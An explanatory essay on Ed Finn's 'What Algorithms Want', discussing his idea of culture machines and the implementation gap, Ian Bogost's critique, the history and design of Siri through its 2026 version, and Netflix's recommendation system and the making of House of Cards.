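# Ed Finn's case studies in "What Algorithms Want": Siri, Netflix, Uber and Bitcoin

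## The book and how it reads algorithms

Ed Finn's *What Algorithms Want* (2017) studies computer systems as part of culture. It examines what happens when people rely on software to answer questions, choose films, hail cars or keep track of money, and what they believe about the software as they use it. Finn came to the subject from literature. He is the founding director of Arizona State University's Center for Science and the Imagination, and he also taught in the university's English department when MIT Press published the book. He reads a search engine or a taxi app much as a critic reads a novel, asking how it works, which assumptions its makers built in and what its users have to supply.

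After an introduction and a first chapter on what an algorithm is, Finn turns to cases. He discusses Siri, Apple's voice assistant, in chapter 2, "Building the Star Trek Computer". Chapter 3 is about Netflix and its political drama *House of Cards*. Uber is discussed in chapter 4, which takes its title from *Cow Clicker*, a parody of Facebook games. Chapter 5 covers the digital currency Bitcoin and high-speed share trading. The book ends with a short coda on "the algorithmic imagination".

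### Culture machines and the implementation gap

The word "algorithm" has an old and narrow meaning. In *Algorithms*, the economist John Quiggin (2018) defines it as a well-defined formal procedure for deriving a verifiable solution to a mathematical problem, and gives Euclid's method for finding the greatest common divisor as the standard example. For 48 and 18, the method divides 48 by 18, leaving a remainder of 12. It then divides 18 by 12, leaving 6, and 12 by 6, leaving 0, so the answer is 6. The remainders shrink at every step, so the procedure has to stop, and everyone who follows it correctly gets the same result.

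Finn studies what he calls culture machines, each of which is an algorithm together with the people, data, hardware and assumptions that make it work. Umut Yener Kara (2017), in *Culture on Alien Shores*, quotes his definition from the book's second page, "complex assemblages of abstractions, processes, and people". In an interview with New Humanist, Finn called them "tangles". His article *Algorithms Are Like Kirk, Not Spock* complains that technologists present their algorithms as if they had the rationality of Spock, the logical science officer in *Star Trek*. Scott Selisker explains in the Los Angeles Review of Books that a working program is a record of human assumptions, exceptions and tweaks, so it resembles Captain Kirk's log of difficult decisions more than any rulebook Spock might quote.

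The implementation gap is Finn's term for the difference between an algorithm's clean model and what happens when the algorithm runs among people. He considers it the most important thing to know about algorithmic systems and "the thing we most frequently misunderstand". Selisker gives the example of Google Maps, whose engineers found that they could improve on existing traffic reports by measuring the location and speed of people who had the map open. That narrowed the gap between map and road. But a map that sends enough drivers down a quiet side street also makes that street busier. In a passage quoted by John Reader (2020) in *Review of 'What Algorithms Want'*, Finn writes that "Implementation runs both ways": whoever builds a machine to deal with the world also changes the part of the world it deals with.

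Finn's argument also depends on the term effective computability. A mathematical problem is effectively computable if some fixed list of instructions, followed mechanically, gives the right answer to every instance in finitely many steps. Euclid's problem meets this definition, but in 1936 Alonzo Church and Alan Turing each proved that some precisely stated problems in logic do not. Finn told New Humanist that such results dismayed mathematicians because the range of solvable problems looked so small beside the rest of mathematics. He said people have since kept expanding that range to include more and more of cultural life, including driving.

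In *Algorithms Are Redrawing the Space for Cultural Imagination*, an excerpt from the book, Finn stretches the term "effective computability" by writing of a desire embedded in it "to make everything computable". A desire is different from a theorem, so the connection between them needs explaining. "Which film would this person enjoy tonight?" is neither computable nor uncomputable until somebody defines what would count as the right answer. Somebody first has to replace it with a question that a machine can handle, such as "how many stars will this person give?" Finn is interested in this substitution, which has to happen before the mathematics applies.

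### Reading a four-star rating

Finn calls his method algorithmic reading, which means interpreting a system through its process, its abstractions, its implementation and the imagination around it. In an ASU News interview, *What do algorithms really want?*, he gives the example of two people who each rate a film four stars out of five on Netflix and mean completely different things. Finn uses the example to illustrate abstraction, but it can illustrate the whole method. Suppose one viewer admired the photography but never wants to watch the film again, while the other gave it four stars because it kept the children quiet for two hours.

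Process means the rules a system uses to turn inputs into results. Finn says that how Facebook's news feed selects items matters more than which items it displays. A common way to recommend films is to find people whose past ratings agree and offer each of them what the others liked. Our two viewers both gave this one film 4 stars, so the rule counts them as alike and becomes slightly more likely to recommend cartoons to the photography lover. A critic who reads for process examines that rule and spends little time on whether a particular recommendation was good.

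An abstraction is a simplified model that keeps what a computer can handle and leaves out the rest. Kara reports from the book that computers consist of such models stacked on one another: binary code stands in for voltages, programming languages for binary code, and the picture on the screen for the program. Platforms extend the stack to friendship, trust and taste. In Reader's summary, every abstraction has a remainder, which in the example is each viewer's reason. This remainder can be partly recovered. A single film made the two viewers look identical, but after a few hundred ratings their records will diverge, and the statistics will then show that they differ and along which lines their scores differ. Their reasons will remain unrecorded unless somebody finds another way to capture them.

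Once a rating system is implemented, people use it at home, and Finn calls computation in such real-world settings "messy and contingent". Suppose three people share one account. One gives high marks to films he feels he ought to like, and another rates strategically because she has noticed that her ratings change what comes up next. The ratings then no longer measure quite what the designers intended, and employees have to patch the model. Finn stresses the human side of this adjustment, arguing that people reshape themselves around software, for example by speaking differently so that a machine can follow.

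Imagination covers what people believe about the system and what they come to think of with its help. "We are already imagining in concert with our machines," Finn writes, and for the two viewers that might mean a taste for a kind of film that neither would have looked for. Kara finds this the most interesting and most speculative part of the book, and notes Finn's concession that crediting computers with imagination may be anthropomorphism. As an example of belief, Finn describes a listener who accepts a streaming station's not-quite-right songs because "a magic algorithm selected them". The science writer Brian Clegg (2017), in a review also titled *What Algorithms Want*, objects that people accept such songs because they don't have an hour to spare to make a playlist. Clegg's explanation is simpler and probably fits many listeners better than Finn's.

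### Does the model describe taste, or is taste a model?

Engineers mostly hold what Finn calls the pragmatic view, that an algorithm is a way of solving a problem and succeeds if the solution works. The book describes them as "agnostic about the universe as a system", a line Richard Marshall quotes in another review titled *What Algorithms Want*. Computationalism is the much stronger view that the world, including minds and culture, is itself a kind of computation. The best-known advocate Finn discusses is the computer scientist Stephen Wolfram. A pragmatist treats the predicted four stars as a useful stand-in for taste. A computationalist believes taste is already a computation, so whatever the model has left out is only data that nobody has collected yet.

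Reviewers disagree about how Finn relates the pragmatic and computationalist definitions of the algorithm. In his review of *What Algorithms Want*, Geoffrey Gimse (2017) reads the first chapter as a history that moves from the pragmatic definition to a computationalist one. Kara takes computationalism to be the unstated philosophy beneath the engineers' definitions, which Finn wants to expose. Marshall describes soft and hard versions of one doctrine, both present at once. None of them shows that Finn holds this view himself. The inkdroid blog post *culture machines* (2017) quotes a passage in which Finn lists what "we believe" about code, including that algorithms embody "the mathematical substrate of reality". The passage is best read as a report of a common faith.

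Clegg complains that Finn discusses psychohistory, Isaac Asimov's fictional science of predicting whole societies, without mentioning that chaos theory rules out useful forecasts of anything so complex. This counts against the hope of prediction but doesn't refute the hard doctrine, since a chaotic system can follow exact rules and still be unpredictable because tiny measurement errors grow.

Finn uses the term "algorithmic arbitrage" for profiting from the gap between what computers can process and what people value. In finance, arbitrage means buying something in one market and selling it at once for more in another. Gimse reports that Finn expects algorithmic arbitrage to become more important.

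### Bogost's objection

Ian Bogost, a media scholar and the designer of *Cow Clicker*, challenges much of this vocabulary in *The Cathedral of Computation*, an essay that Finn draws on. It appeared in The Atlantic in 2015, two years before Finn's book. Bogost suggests replacing the word "algorithm" with "God" whenever somebody uses it, to see whether the meaning changes. He thinks it seldom will. He argues that each age explains itself by its newest machine and mistakes the metaphor for the final truth. People once thought their brains ran like clockwork, for example, and now think they run like computers.

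Bogost argues against the adjective "algorithmic" by taking systems apart. Producing a rubber duck takes not only a machine but also vinyl, the hands of Chinese workers, diesel and shipping containers. He calls Google "a monstrosity", a confluence of data centers, air conditioners, security guards and financial markets. Google Maps depends on satellites, cars with drivers, cameras on roofs and privacy law. "That's not algorithmic culture," he concludes in a passage quoted by The Living Library, "it's just, well, culture". In his view, calling the whole system an algorithm repeats the myth that one pure and simple procedure lies at its center.

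Michael Sacasas describes the practical consequences of this mistake in The Hedgehog Review's *Algorithms Who Art in Apps, Hallowed Be Thy Code*. When people say "the algorithm" caused a change, the change looks inevitable and nobody has to answer for it. People who treat the algorithm as a god will also take its output as scripture, although it offers only one limited view of things. A later writer at Crooked Timber (2024) makes the political point more bluntly, arguing that the heads of the platforms want the public to accept "The Algorithm" as the explanation because it feels like criticism while confirming their story about their own genius.

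Finn takes a great deal from this. Reader traces to Bogost both the idea that people trust algorithms as a matter of faith and the picture of them as sprawling assemblages of labor, materials and ideological choices. Finn's culture machine is very nearly what Bogost calls a monstrosity. Finn's idea of abstraction also has a counterpart in Bogost's description of algorithms as caricatures, which capture some of a system's logic and discard the rest. In the conclusion that Elezea's *Algorithms aren't gods* (2015) singles out, Bogost grants that algorithms influence the world, sometimes profoundly.

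They disagree about whether the adjective adds anything. Finn describes the culture machine as porous, constantly exchanging material with the systems around it, but in a passage that Marshall quotes he also holds that effective computability is "central to its formal identity", which gives him a reason to keep the word. The duck's vinyl places no requirements on its owner comparable to those that software places on the other parts of Google Maps. A street, a restaurant or a legal restriction has to become data in a certain format before it can appear on the map, and the software is the only part that constrains the others in this way.

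Finn also takes faith in algorithms more seriously as an object of study than Bogost does. Bogost treats it as reason turning into its opposite, while Finn sees it as continuing an old tradition in which certain words, such as a marriage vow or a curse, do things as well as describe them. Sacasas indirectly gives Finn some support by citing the historian David Noble, who argued that Western technology and religion have developed together since around the first millennium.

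Bogost still has the stronger argument about responsibility. Finn mostly denies that algorithms have intentions, but writing about what they do, under a title about what they want, makes it easy to forget the people who set them up.

### Elastic terms

The most common complaint about the book is that the meanings of its terms shift. On Goodreads, Peter Aronson objects that Finn uses "algorithm" for programs, interfaces, software systems and websites, and "effective computability" in too many ways to keep track of. Another Goodreads reader counts "about 17 different kinds of 'arbitrage'". Clegg, who dislikes Finn's fondness for "fungible" and "imbricate", was reminded at times of the hoax in which the physicist Alan Sokal got a cultural studies journal to print deliberate nonsense. Kara is much friendlier, calling the book stylish and highly original, but finds it sometimes unfocused and rather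 short on the method Finn announces. Clegg still gave the book four stars, as did 106 Goodreads readers.

The complaint is weaker against "algorithm" than against some other terms. Kara points out that scholars in the field commonly use the word for the whole apparatus, and Finn says that he is doing so. A Goodreads reviewer, Jan D., adds that Finn's usage is broader than a computer scientist's but always refers to systems that solve or try to solve abstract problems, never to modern computing in general. The strict definition would also exclude most of what needs explaining, since a formal procedure alone cannot explain a television series or a taxi fare.

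"Effective computability" is harder to defend. A reader who misses the change in meaning may wrongly suppose that Turing proved something about taste. "Arbitrage" is the hardest to defend, because nearly every business profits from some gap between what it handles and what its customers value. The term is informative only where one can name both sides of the gap.

A loose vocabulary could hide the differences between Siri, Netflix, Uber and Bitcoin, so it is safer to ask the same questions about each. What judgment do people hand over, and did they make it themselves before? What does the model leave out, and does anyone miss it? Who still makes the decisions? If Bogost is right, someone always does, and talking about "the algorithm" makes it harder to identify them.

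## Siri and the wish for a computer that knows what you want

Apple built Siri into the iPhone in October 2011, and people speak to it to set an alarm, send a message or find somewhere to eat. Finn's chapter on Siri starts with military research and goes on to Google, an eighteenth-century encyclopedia and a film about a man in love with his operating system. All of these relate to two old desires that Finn describes in his excerpt, for perfect knowledge of the universe and perfect knowledge of ourselves.

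### From CALO to the iPhone

In 2003 DARPA, the research agency of the US Defense Department, chose the non-profit institute SRI International to lead the development of a computerized office assistant called CALO (Cognitive Assistant that Learns and Organizes), which it hoped would help military commanders handle paperwork and too much information. The five-year project involved about 500 people and cost $150 million. According to a 2013 HuffPost history of Siri, 27 teams produced the parts, and the assembled program was tested every year on what it had learned. If someone dropped out of a meeting, CALO could decide whether to cancel it based on that person's role, then send new invitations and find a room. It learned as it worked, from what its user did, while earlier programs had mostly learned from a fixed set of data.

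Adam Cheyer, the engineer who put CALO's pieces together, founded a start-up with Dag Kittlaus and Tom Gruber to bring a smaller assistant to phones. They released Siri as an independent iPhone app in February 2010. It drew on 42 web services and could buy cinema tickets, reserve a table or order a taxi. Kittlaus and a designer also wrote a personality for it, so someone who asked about gyms might get the reply "Yeah, your grip feels weak." Steve Jobs called Kittlaus three weeks after the launch, and Apple bought the company in April 2010, according to *Voice Assistants (Siri)* (Giacaglia, 2022).

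Under Apple, Siri gained a speaking voice, more languages and access to about a dozen of the phone's own tools. It stopped swearing and lost most of its outside services, and iPhone users could not book a table through it again until 2012. Finn blames the lost flexibility on the lawyers and contracts now needed before Siri could use another company's data. He writes of the original Siri that "the software didn't just know things, it was also knowing," in a passage quoted in Marshall's *What Algorithms Want*.

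Kara complains that the pages on Siri rarely get beyond historical detail and implementation, apart from some remarks on its emotional and gendered design. That seems a fair description, but the history does support Finn's idea of the culture machine. In 2011 Apple already had the technology to connect Siri to a booking service but lacked signed agreements. A critic who studied only the code would have missed this.

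### How "a table for two tonight" becomes a booking

A week before the Siri app came out, Gruber (2010) demonstrated it in *Big Think Small Screen* by asking for a table for two at a named restaurant at 7:30 the next evening. A vaguer request, such as "a table for two tonight", would leave out the restaurant and the exact time.

The phone sends a recording to a server, where speech recognition software turns it into text. The software uses expectations about what people ask an assistant. If a noisy recording could be "closest call Felicia" or "closest coffee shop", the second is more likely, because "closest" usually describes a place. The program then looks in the text for things it has a model of, and pays little attention to grammar. "Table for two" matches its model of dining out. The Siri team's patent application, reproduced by USPTO.report, outlines such a model, in which a restaurant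 has a name, a cuisine and a location, and a meal has a time and a party size. The reservation service needs the party size to make a booking.

Programmers call the blanks in such a form slots. For this request, they might look like this:

| Slot | Value | Where it comes from |
|---|---|---|
| Party size | 2 | The words "for two" |
| Date | Today | The word "tonight" and the phone's clock |
| Area | Nearby | The phone's location sensor |
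| Time | Missing | The assistant prompts for it |
| Restaurant | Missing | The user chooses from partners' listings |

The program sends queries to several partner services, perhaps one for reviews and another for available tables. It then merges the results, which includes working out whether two listings describe the same restaurant. The user picks a restaurant and confirms.

Like every abstraction, this form leaves something out, in this case why two people are having dinner. A couple celebrating an anniversary and a manager about to dismiss an employee would fill the slots the same way, although a human secretary would probably send them to different restaurants. In another demonstration, Gruber asked for a romantic Italian restaurant near his office, and the app found one whose reviews called it romantic. This is a sensible substitute, but it uses strangers' idea of romance instead of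 the couple's.

Finn writes, in a line that Reader quotes, that Siri depends on "a deep well, a cistern of human attention and input". Diners write the reviews and restaurants report their free tables. Giacaglia explains that programmers have to write code by hand for each partner service because each has its own interface. This work is ongoing because restaurants close and menus change, and an old listing can send people to a closed restaurant.

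### Google's Star Trek computer and Diderot's encyclopedia

The early Siri covered a few subjects, using what Finn calls a "relatively small set of curated data taxonomies". Google wanted to cover everything, and took as its model the ship's computer in *Star Trek*, which answers any question the crew ask aloud. Finn contrasts Siri's listings with Google's Knowledge Graph, a database of people, places and things and the relations between them. The Knowledge Graph draws on everything Google's search crawlers collect.

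Finn thinks this project changes Google's users as well as its machines. He cites research showing that using Google alters how people remember, and invites anyone over 30 to count the phone numbers they still know by heart. Google also began to answer questions before people asked them. Google Now, its assistant of the early 2010s, advised people to leave early for a meeting if traffic was bad. Finn warns that Google is "assembling a map that at times threatens to upstage the territory". For example, someone who chooses restaurants only from the listings will never consider one that isn't listed.

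He compares this with the *Encyclopédie*, the reference work that Denis Diderot and Jean d'Alembert began publishing in 1751 to gather human knowledge. He writes that it "took on the same radical project". Kara finds the analogy interesting but suspects that Finn pushes it too far, because one project is commercial and the other philosophical. Kara also doubts that the Enlightenment philosophers would have approved of the way Google connects things.

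The *Encyclopédie* was also a business, and its Parisian publishers made a good profit selling it by subscription. But its readers paid for it, whereas advertisers pay for most of what Google does. In HuffPost's example, a spouse knows not to suggest the steakhouse to someone with a heart condition, but Google's assistant might suggest it if the steakhouse had bought a lot of advertising. An encyclopedia's publisher doesn't face that conflict every time a reader looks something up.

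Finn does know about the commercial side. He told New Humanist that people who don't understand how Google or Facebook handles their information are products being marketed to others. Yet when ASU News asked which algorithm he relied on most, he named Google and said it seemed committed to "extending the minds of its users". Kara's objection therefore stands, as the comparison captures the ambition of the two projects well but mostly leaves out who pays for the answers.

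### *Her* and the question in the title

Finn treats Samantha, the operating system in Spike Jonze's film *Her* (2013), as Siri taken to its logical extreme. Samantha runs the digital life of Theodore, a lonely man who falls in love with her. She outgrows him and leaves with all the other operating systems for a place he can't imagine. Finn reads the film as a parable about intimacy with search engines and assistants, to which people already confide things they would hesitate to tell their closest friends.

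Here Finn answers the question in his title. He says that algorithms, like Samantha, want "to know us completely", as both a lover and a scientist would, and to rise to a higher form of knowledge. He takes the image of this ascent from Plato's *Symposium*, in which love begins with physical desire and climbs through souls, laws and knowledge to beauty itself.

But when New Humanist asked Finn whether algorithms have intentions, he replied, "For the most part, no." He said that people put great effort into imagining these intentions, for example by learning the setup lines so that Siri can deliver a half-funny joke. He also said that in 1997 the chess champion Garry Kasparov took a strange move by IBM's computer Deep Blue as proof of a profound intelligence, when it was the result of a bug. Finn made a partial exception for a Google DeepMind system that taught itself Atari games, in which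 he saw a glimpse of real intention.

The two answers are compatible if the book's answer describes people's fantasies and companies' plans. Siri's makers had a reason to want it to know more about people, though Siri itself had no wish to know anybody in 2017. Such a system works better the more it knows about a person's life, as Gruber points out in InternetNews' *iPhone's Next Phase*. "Algorithms want to know us" is therefore a fair summary of the business, though it would be clearer to name the companies. The climb up Plato's ladder is harder to restate this way, because it fits Samantha but matches nothing in the early Siri.

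Samantha can also leave, which no real digital assistant can do. In discussing this part of the book, Marshall quotes the journalist Annalee Newitz, who calls digital assistants "more like slaves than modern women". Newitz adds that the ideal slave would be like a mother, who never rebels because she loves selflessly. Apple's presentation of Siri fits this description. At the launch in 2011, an executive asked Siri who it was, and it answered, "I am a humble personal assistant." The slogan was "Your wish is its command". The start-up's version of Siri also took orders, but it was ruder and less servile. An assistant can book a table without a feminine or humble persona, so the designers chose to give Siri both traits.

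### Who adapts to whom

Siri's founders promised an assistant that would learn. Gruber (2009) wrote in *Siri*, the abstract of a talk to a technical audience, that a virtual assistant "gets to know you, acts on your behalf, and gets better with time". The app could send a taxi to a user's home or office without being told the address each time. But when Apple bought the company, the founders were still planning to add CALO's more advanced learning, which would have let Siri offer personal advice.

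The designers had already worked out how to teach users what to ask. The patent application describes a component that would "guide the user toward inputs that may be acted upon" by the available services. Someone about to type might see a list of opening words such as "find", "buy" and "reserve". The application presents this as an advantage because people then put their effort into requests that may succeed. The original app did include this kind of guidance, showing a screen of sample questions with every query.

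Apple's version gave users much less guidance, and they had to discover its limits by trial and error. Siri understood 91% of queries and answered 77% correctly when the investment bank Piper Jaffray tested it in December 2012. The bank did not study how people reacted to Siri's mistakes, but many probably went back to using it only for the weather and alarms.

All this supports Finn's claim that people adjust their speech for machines and so become "more knowable" to them. It is weaker evidence that assistants change what people want. Someone who learns to say "set an alarm for seven" instead of "don't let me oversleep" still wants to get up just as much.

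Vague requests give an assistant more room to influence the user. When Gruber asked what was happening at the weekend, the app returned events ranked by popularity and distance, some with tickets for sale, and the start-up took a commission on purchases. A walk by the river with a friend would not have been on the list. A person who asked every Friday might come to think of weekends as something to buy tickets for, although nothing in Siri's early record shows that this happened, and such a change would be hard to detect. Gimse's *What Algorithms Want* notes that Finn sees the gap between people and assistants as a human limitation as well as a technical one. People often have no definite preference until they see the options, so finding out what they want then is almost the same as shaping it.

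### Siri in 2026

Apple has since replaced the assistant that Finn wrote about. Apple (2026) announced "Siri AI" in June as an entirely new version, and released it in September with iOS 27. It uses the web to answer questions on virtually any topic, takes account of what is on the screen, and finds information in the user's messages, emails and photos. A separate app lets people return to earlier conversations. Apple also said in June that it would delay Siri AI on iPhones and iPads in the European Union, and blamed the Digital Markets Act, an EU law that limits the power of large platforms.

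The new features use five AI models, two running on the device and three in data centers. MacStories' *The Third Generation of Apple's Foundation Models and AFM Core Advanced* quotes Apple's statement that it built them "in collaboration with Google". When the companies announced their partnership, *Apple's Foundation Models Will Be Gemini* reported that Apple's models would be based on Google's Gemini models. MacStories describes the data center models as Apple's own, refined with data from Google.

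Finn's contrast between Apple and Google no longer holds. Siri is not confined to a few curated subjects any more, and Google helped build the models it runs on. Siri now serves both of the desires Finn described, since it draws on the web for knowledge of the world and on private messages for knowledge of the user. In 2017 Selisker wrote in the Los Angeles Review of Books that the perfect Star Trek computer was "an impossible fantasy". A perfect one may still be, but ordinary phones now answer spoken questions on almost any subject.

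Finn's remark about adjusting our speech has also become dated. A modern language model learns from huge amounts of text that people have written, so it still depends on Finn's cistern, but it can interpret requests that no programmer foresaw. People therefore have less need to learn the right words, but they still have to find out what is worth asking. Articles now help them do this, as the old screen of sample questions once did. For example, *Here are 100+ things Siri AI can do on your iPhone* (Christoffel, 2026), published in the week of the release, reported on a trial of 125 requests by the reviewer David Pogue.

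The change matters most for what the booking form left out. A restaurant still needs to know the time and the number of guests, so those slots remain. But an assistant may now be able to learn the reason for the dinner, because the couple have probably mentioned their anniversary in a message. It would have to search their private messages to find this out, but it could then suggest somewhere quiet, as a good secretary would.

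## Netflix and the making of House of Cards

People who open Netflix usually want a good film for tonight, but many couldn't describe it if asked. Netflix started in the late 1990s by posting DVDs to its customers, and it has since changed several times how it guesses what they would like. Finn follows these changes in his third chapter, then argues that the same way of thinking influenced *House of Cards*, the political drama that Netflix released in February 2013. In it, Kevin Spacey plays Frank Underwood, a congressman who lies and murders his way to the presidency.

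### From star ratings to micro-genres

In its DVD years Netflix used a program called Cinematch to predict how many stars out of five a customer would give a film, based on past ratings from that customer and others. In 2006 the company announced the Netflix Prize, a million dollars for anyone who could make the predictions 10 percent more accurate. Netflix measured accuracy by squaring each prediction's error in stars, averaging the squares and taking the square root, so one miss of two stars counted as much as four misses of one star.

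A team won the Netflix Prize in 2009, but Netflix never used the winning method. Its engineers later explained that the extra accuracy did not justify the work. Predicting star ratings was also about to matter much less, because the company was moving into streaming and, Kara reports, found star ratings inadequate by themselves.

Streaming let Netflix record what people did as well as what they said they liked. Selisker writes in the Los Angeles Review of Books that this included the time of day they watched, what they binged on and how soon they gave up on a film. Finn calls the result "a model of live user behavior in their various apps" (quoted in the blog post *Netflix and Algorithms*, 2023). A viewer may rate films out of duty but spend his evenings on sitcoms, and the new model would reflect what he watched. The model is still an abstraction, since a person asleep on the sofa can look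 like a devoted viewer.

Ratings and viewing times don't show what a film is about, so Netflix also paid people to describe its films. Todd Yellin, the executive behind the scheme, wrote a 24-page guide to tagging and tagged the early films himself, according to a 2014 Atlantic article by Alexis Madrigal quoted in Pixel Envy's *How Netflix Reverse Engineered Hollywood*. By 2019 the company's taggers were recording more than 200 facts about a story. Software combines the tags into micro-genres, such as "Visually-striking Inspiring Documentaries". Just twenty moods, thirty subjects and ten basic genres would allow 6,000 combinations.

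Madrigal counted 76,897 micro-genres. TVWeek's *How Many Subgenres Does Netflix Have?* (2014) confirms this number by quoting the article. Kara gives the number as 76,879, with the last two digits swapped.

A surprising number of categories featured Raymond Burr, the star of *Perry Mason*, and neither Yellin nor Madrigal (2014) could say why. Finn sees a role for magic here, as "a way to bridge causal gaps in complex systems", in a passage that Karin van Es (2022) quotes in *Netflix & Big Data*. The explanation may simply be that Burr made a long run of *Perry Mason* television films, which taggers would probably have described in much the same terms. But Finn is right that anyone who can't explain a result has to take it on trust.

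Finn also thinks Netflix kept its taggers "carefully out of the spotlight" because the brand depended on a belief in computers. The company has since become more open about them. In 2020 three members of its editorial team described their work in a LinkedIn post, though a year later a reader of another post was still surprised to learn that people did this job.

By 2015 the recommendation system influenced about 80 percent of the hours people streamed, according to a paper by two Netflix executives that *The Netflix Nexus* quotes. Recommendations filled most of the screens where people chose what to watch, so the figure doesn't measure how many would have chosen something else without them.

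### Buying the series

Netflix's early publicity made it sound as though a computer had designed *House of Cards*. Van Es reports that Ted Sarandos, the executive in charge of Netflix's programs, said in interviews that the series was "generated by algorithm". In *Big data*, the statistician Roger Peng (2013) summarized the evidence: subscribers liked the director David Fincher's films, Spacey, and the British *House of Cards*, which the BBC had broadcast in 1990. Anyone in all three audiences was very likely to watch the new series.

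Beau Willimon, the head writer, gave a different order of events. He told Bourne, in *Beau Willimon Interview*, that he worked on the first script for almost a year with Fincher and his producing partners. They then signed Spacey and Robin Wright, and looked for a network only after that. So Sarandos used Netflix's data to help value a project that already had its story, director and star, rather than to choose them.

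Other networks wanted to see a pilot of *House of Cards* before committing. Netflix offered two full seasons at a cost of $100 million, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Ted Sarandos upends Hollywood with Netflix revolution* (2013). Ted Sarandos had checked how many subscribers watched political dramas and how many were devoted to Fincher or Spacey, but he also relied on Willimon's script and Fincher's record. He had another reason to be generous, unrelated to data. Netflix was new to making television, and he said there were "100 reasons not to do this with Netflix", so he had to give the makers one great reason to accept.

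Netflix's forecast is hard to judge. The columnist David Carr (2013) wrote in *Giving Viewers What They Want* that the company's executives knew they had a hit before filming began. MIT Technology Review's *House of Cards and Our Future of Algorithmic Programming* quotes Jonathan Friedland, the company's spokesman, expressing only "some confidence" in finding an audience. Netflix said the series became its most streamed title, but it published no ratings, so outsiders couldn't compare the forecast with the result.

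Sarandos gave his best-known account of how he makes decisions to the legal scholar Tim Wu in 2015. "Seventy is the data, and thirty is judgment," he said, according to Leaders League's *Ted Sarandos*. He added that "the thirty needs to be on top", a condition that Marshall's *What Algorithms Want* includes but Kara's summary omits. This changes the meaning a good deal, because if judgment can overrule the data, the 70 percent may describe how much of the information he considers is data, but not who makes the decision.

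Three years later Sarandos reversed the figures. "It's 70 percent gut and 30 percent data," he told Josef Adalian of Vulture for *Inside the Binge Factory*, and Simply Statistics' *The Netflix Data War* (2018) quotes him as adding that data "just supports what you want to do, either way". Van Es links the reversal to a change in how Netflix presented itself. Netflix first wanted to look like a technology company, but then the public grew suspicious of algorithms and the company needed Hollywood's goodwill. She thinks both descriptions fit the company. Neither figure is a measurement, and the meetings may have been much the same in both years.

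### A different trailer for each viewer

The evidence about marketing is much better. Michael Smith and Rahul Telang, two professors who study the entertainment business, told ARF that Netflix made nine trailers for *House of Cards* and aimed them at different subscribers. Spacey's fans saw a trailer that featured him heavily, while women who had watched *Thelma & Louise* saw one about the female characters. A broadcaster could also have made nine trailers, but it wouldn't have known which households to show each one to.

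Finn connects this directly with the purchase, saying in a passage Marshall quotes that Netflix made its two-season bet confident that "it could make fans for this show" by adjusting what each customer saw. A company that forecasts an audience and also controls what millions of people see when they turn on the television can help its own forecast come true. This is probably Finn's best point about Netflix, and an example of what he means when he says implementation runs both ways.

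Netflix has since taken the practice further. Van Es describes how it advertised *Good Will Hunting* to romance fans with a picture of a kiss and to comedy fans with a picture of Robin Williams. Fortune (2024) reported that for *Nyad*, a film about a long-distance swimmer, action fans might see the swimmer in the water and comedy fans might see the two stars bantering.

The method can also mislead viewers. In 2018 some Black subscribers complained that Netflix had advertised the comedy *Like Father* to them with pictures of Black actors who had only small parts. The company replied that it didn't know its customers' race. That may well be true, but a system that chooses pictures based on a person's past clicks can produce much the same result without data on race.

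People at Netflix sometimes overrule the data when choosing pictures to promote shows, too. In a 2016 test, pictures for the comedy *Grace and Frankie* attracted more American viewers when they left out Jane Fonda, one of its two stars. The engineers wanted to follow the data, while the Hollywood staff worried about Fonda's contract and her goodwill, which clicks don't measure.

### Did data shape the series itself?

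Reviewers disagree about whether Finn thinks data shaped the content of *House of Cards*. He writes that after deciding to invest, Netflix used algorithms "to micromanage distribution, not production", and *Netflix and Algorithms* concludes that in his view data didn't drive the content, at least not directly. But ten pages later, in a passage Kara quotes, he writes that "the aesthetic of abstraction permeates the show from inception to delivery". Gimse's *What Algorithms Want* takes him to mean that Netflix tailored the content as well as the marketing. Kara thinks Finn believes this logic marked the series even if Fincher's team never consciously followed it, and this reading best fits both passages.

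The case is strongest if one treats the series and its delivery as a single work. Nearly all subscribers had seen a trailer matched to their viewing history, which told them what kind of show to expect, and their home pages offered *House of Cards* among other things they were likely to enjoy. One viewer expected a Fincher thriller and another a drama about a formidable political wife, but Underwood turned to the camera and spoke to each of them as if they were alone together. Finn discusses these asides at length, and the media scholar Chuck Tryon (2015), in *Building on a House of Cards*, observes that they make viewers accomplices in the crimes. People who are used to a service arranged around them may be especially open to a hero who confides in them. A critic who read only the scripts would miss this context, and Selisker finds Finn persuasive that nobody can fully understand the series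 without it.

Clegg objects in his *What Algorithms Want* that Finn himself admits Netflix gave the makers creative freedom, and that the asides were already one of the most striking features of the BBC series. Willimon confirms the second point in Uproxx's *‘House of Cards’ producer Beau Willimon on writing for Kevin Spacey*, where he names direct address as the biggest thing he took from the original and calls it Shakespearean. Spacey spent the months before filming on tour as Richard III, another murderous politician who shares his plans with the audience. The asides may feel different on a personalized service than they did on the BBC, but because British television used them in 1990, they can't be evidence that Netflix's data shaped the American version.

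Kara objects that there is little evidence that Fincher and his team worked from data. The interviews support this. Willimon says Netflix gave him no notes on the first season, though its staff read scripts, watched each day's footage and came to rehearsed readings. He said in Marketplace's *5 numbers that matter to the ‘House of Cards’ creator* (2014) that he saw almost no viewing figures and wanted none, because writers who have them start pandering to them.

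Willimon, as a writer, has reasons to insist on his independence, just as Netflix once had reasons to boast about its computers. But he also gives details that are harder to dismiss, about two changes prompted by what people noticed on the set. The first season's main subplot, in which the congressman Peter Russo runs for governor, originally belonged to another character. Willimon moved it to Russo during filming because Corey Stoll, who played him, was so good opposite Spacey. As a result, a minor role listed only as "Call Girl" grew into Rachel Posner, an important character.

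The opening scene, in which Underwood strangles an injured dog, is more ambiguous. The MIT Press' *Big Data and the Future of Entertainment Part 2* reports that Netflix's data showed many people stopped watching at that point. Those figures arrived too late to affect the filming, and Netflix left the scene in. The piece explains that a broadcaster with one program in each time slot needs to keep those viewers, whereas Netflix can offer them something else. So nobody wrote the scene from data, but Netflix's way of distributing television made it less risky to keep.

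Finn could reply that data can affect a series without any writer seeing them, by changing the conditions in which the writers work. In The Credits' *Narrative Darwinsim*, Willimon said that knowing he had two seasons affected the writing most. With 26 hours guaranteed, he could introduce something early in the first season and return to it near the end of the second, and he didn't need artificial cliffhangers to keep the series alive. If Sarandos ordered two seasons because of the viewing data, the data had some influence on the plot.

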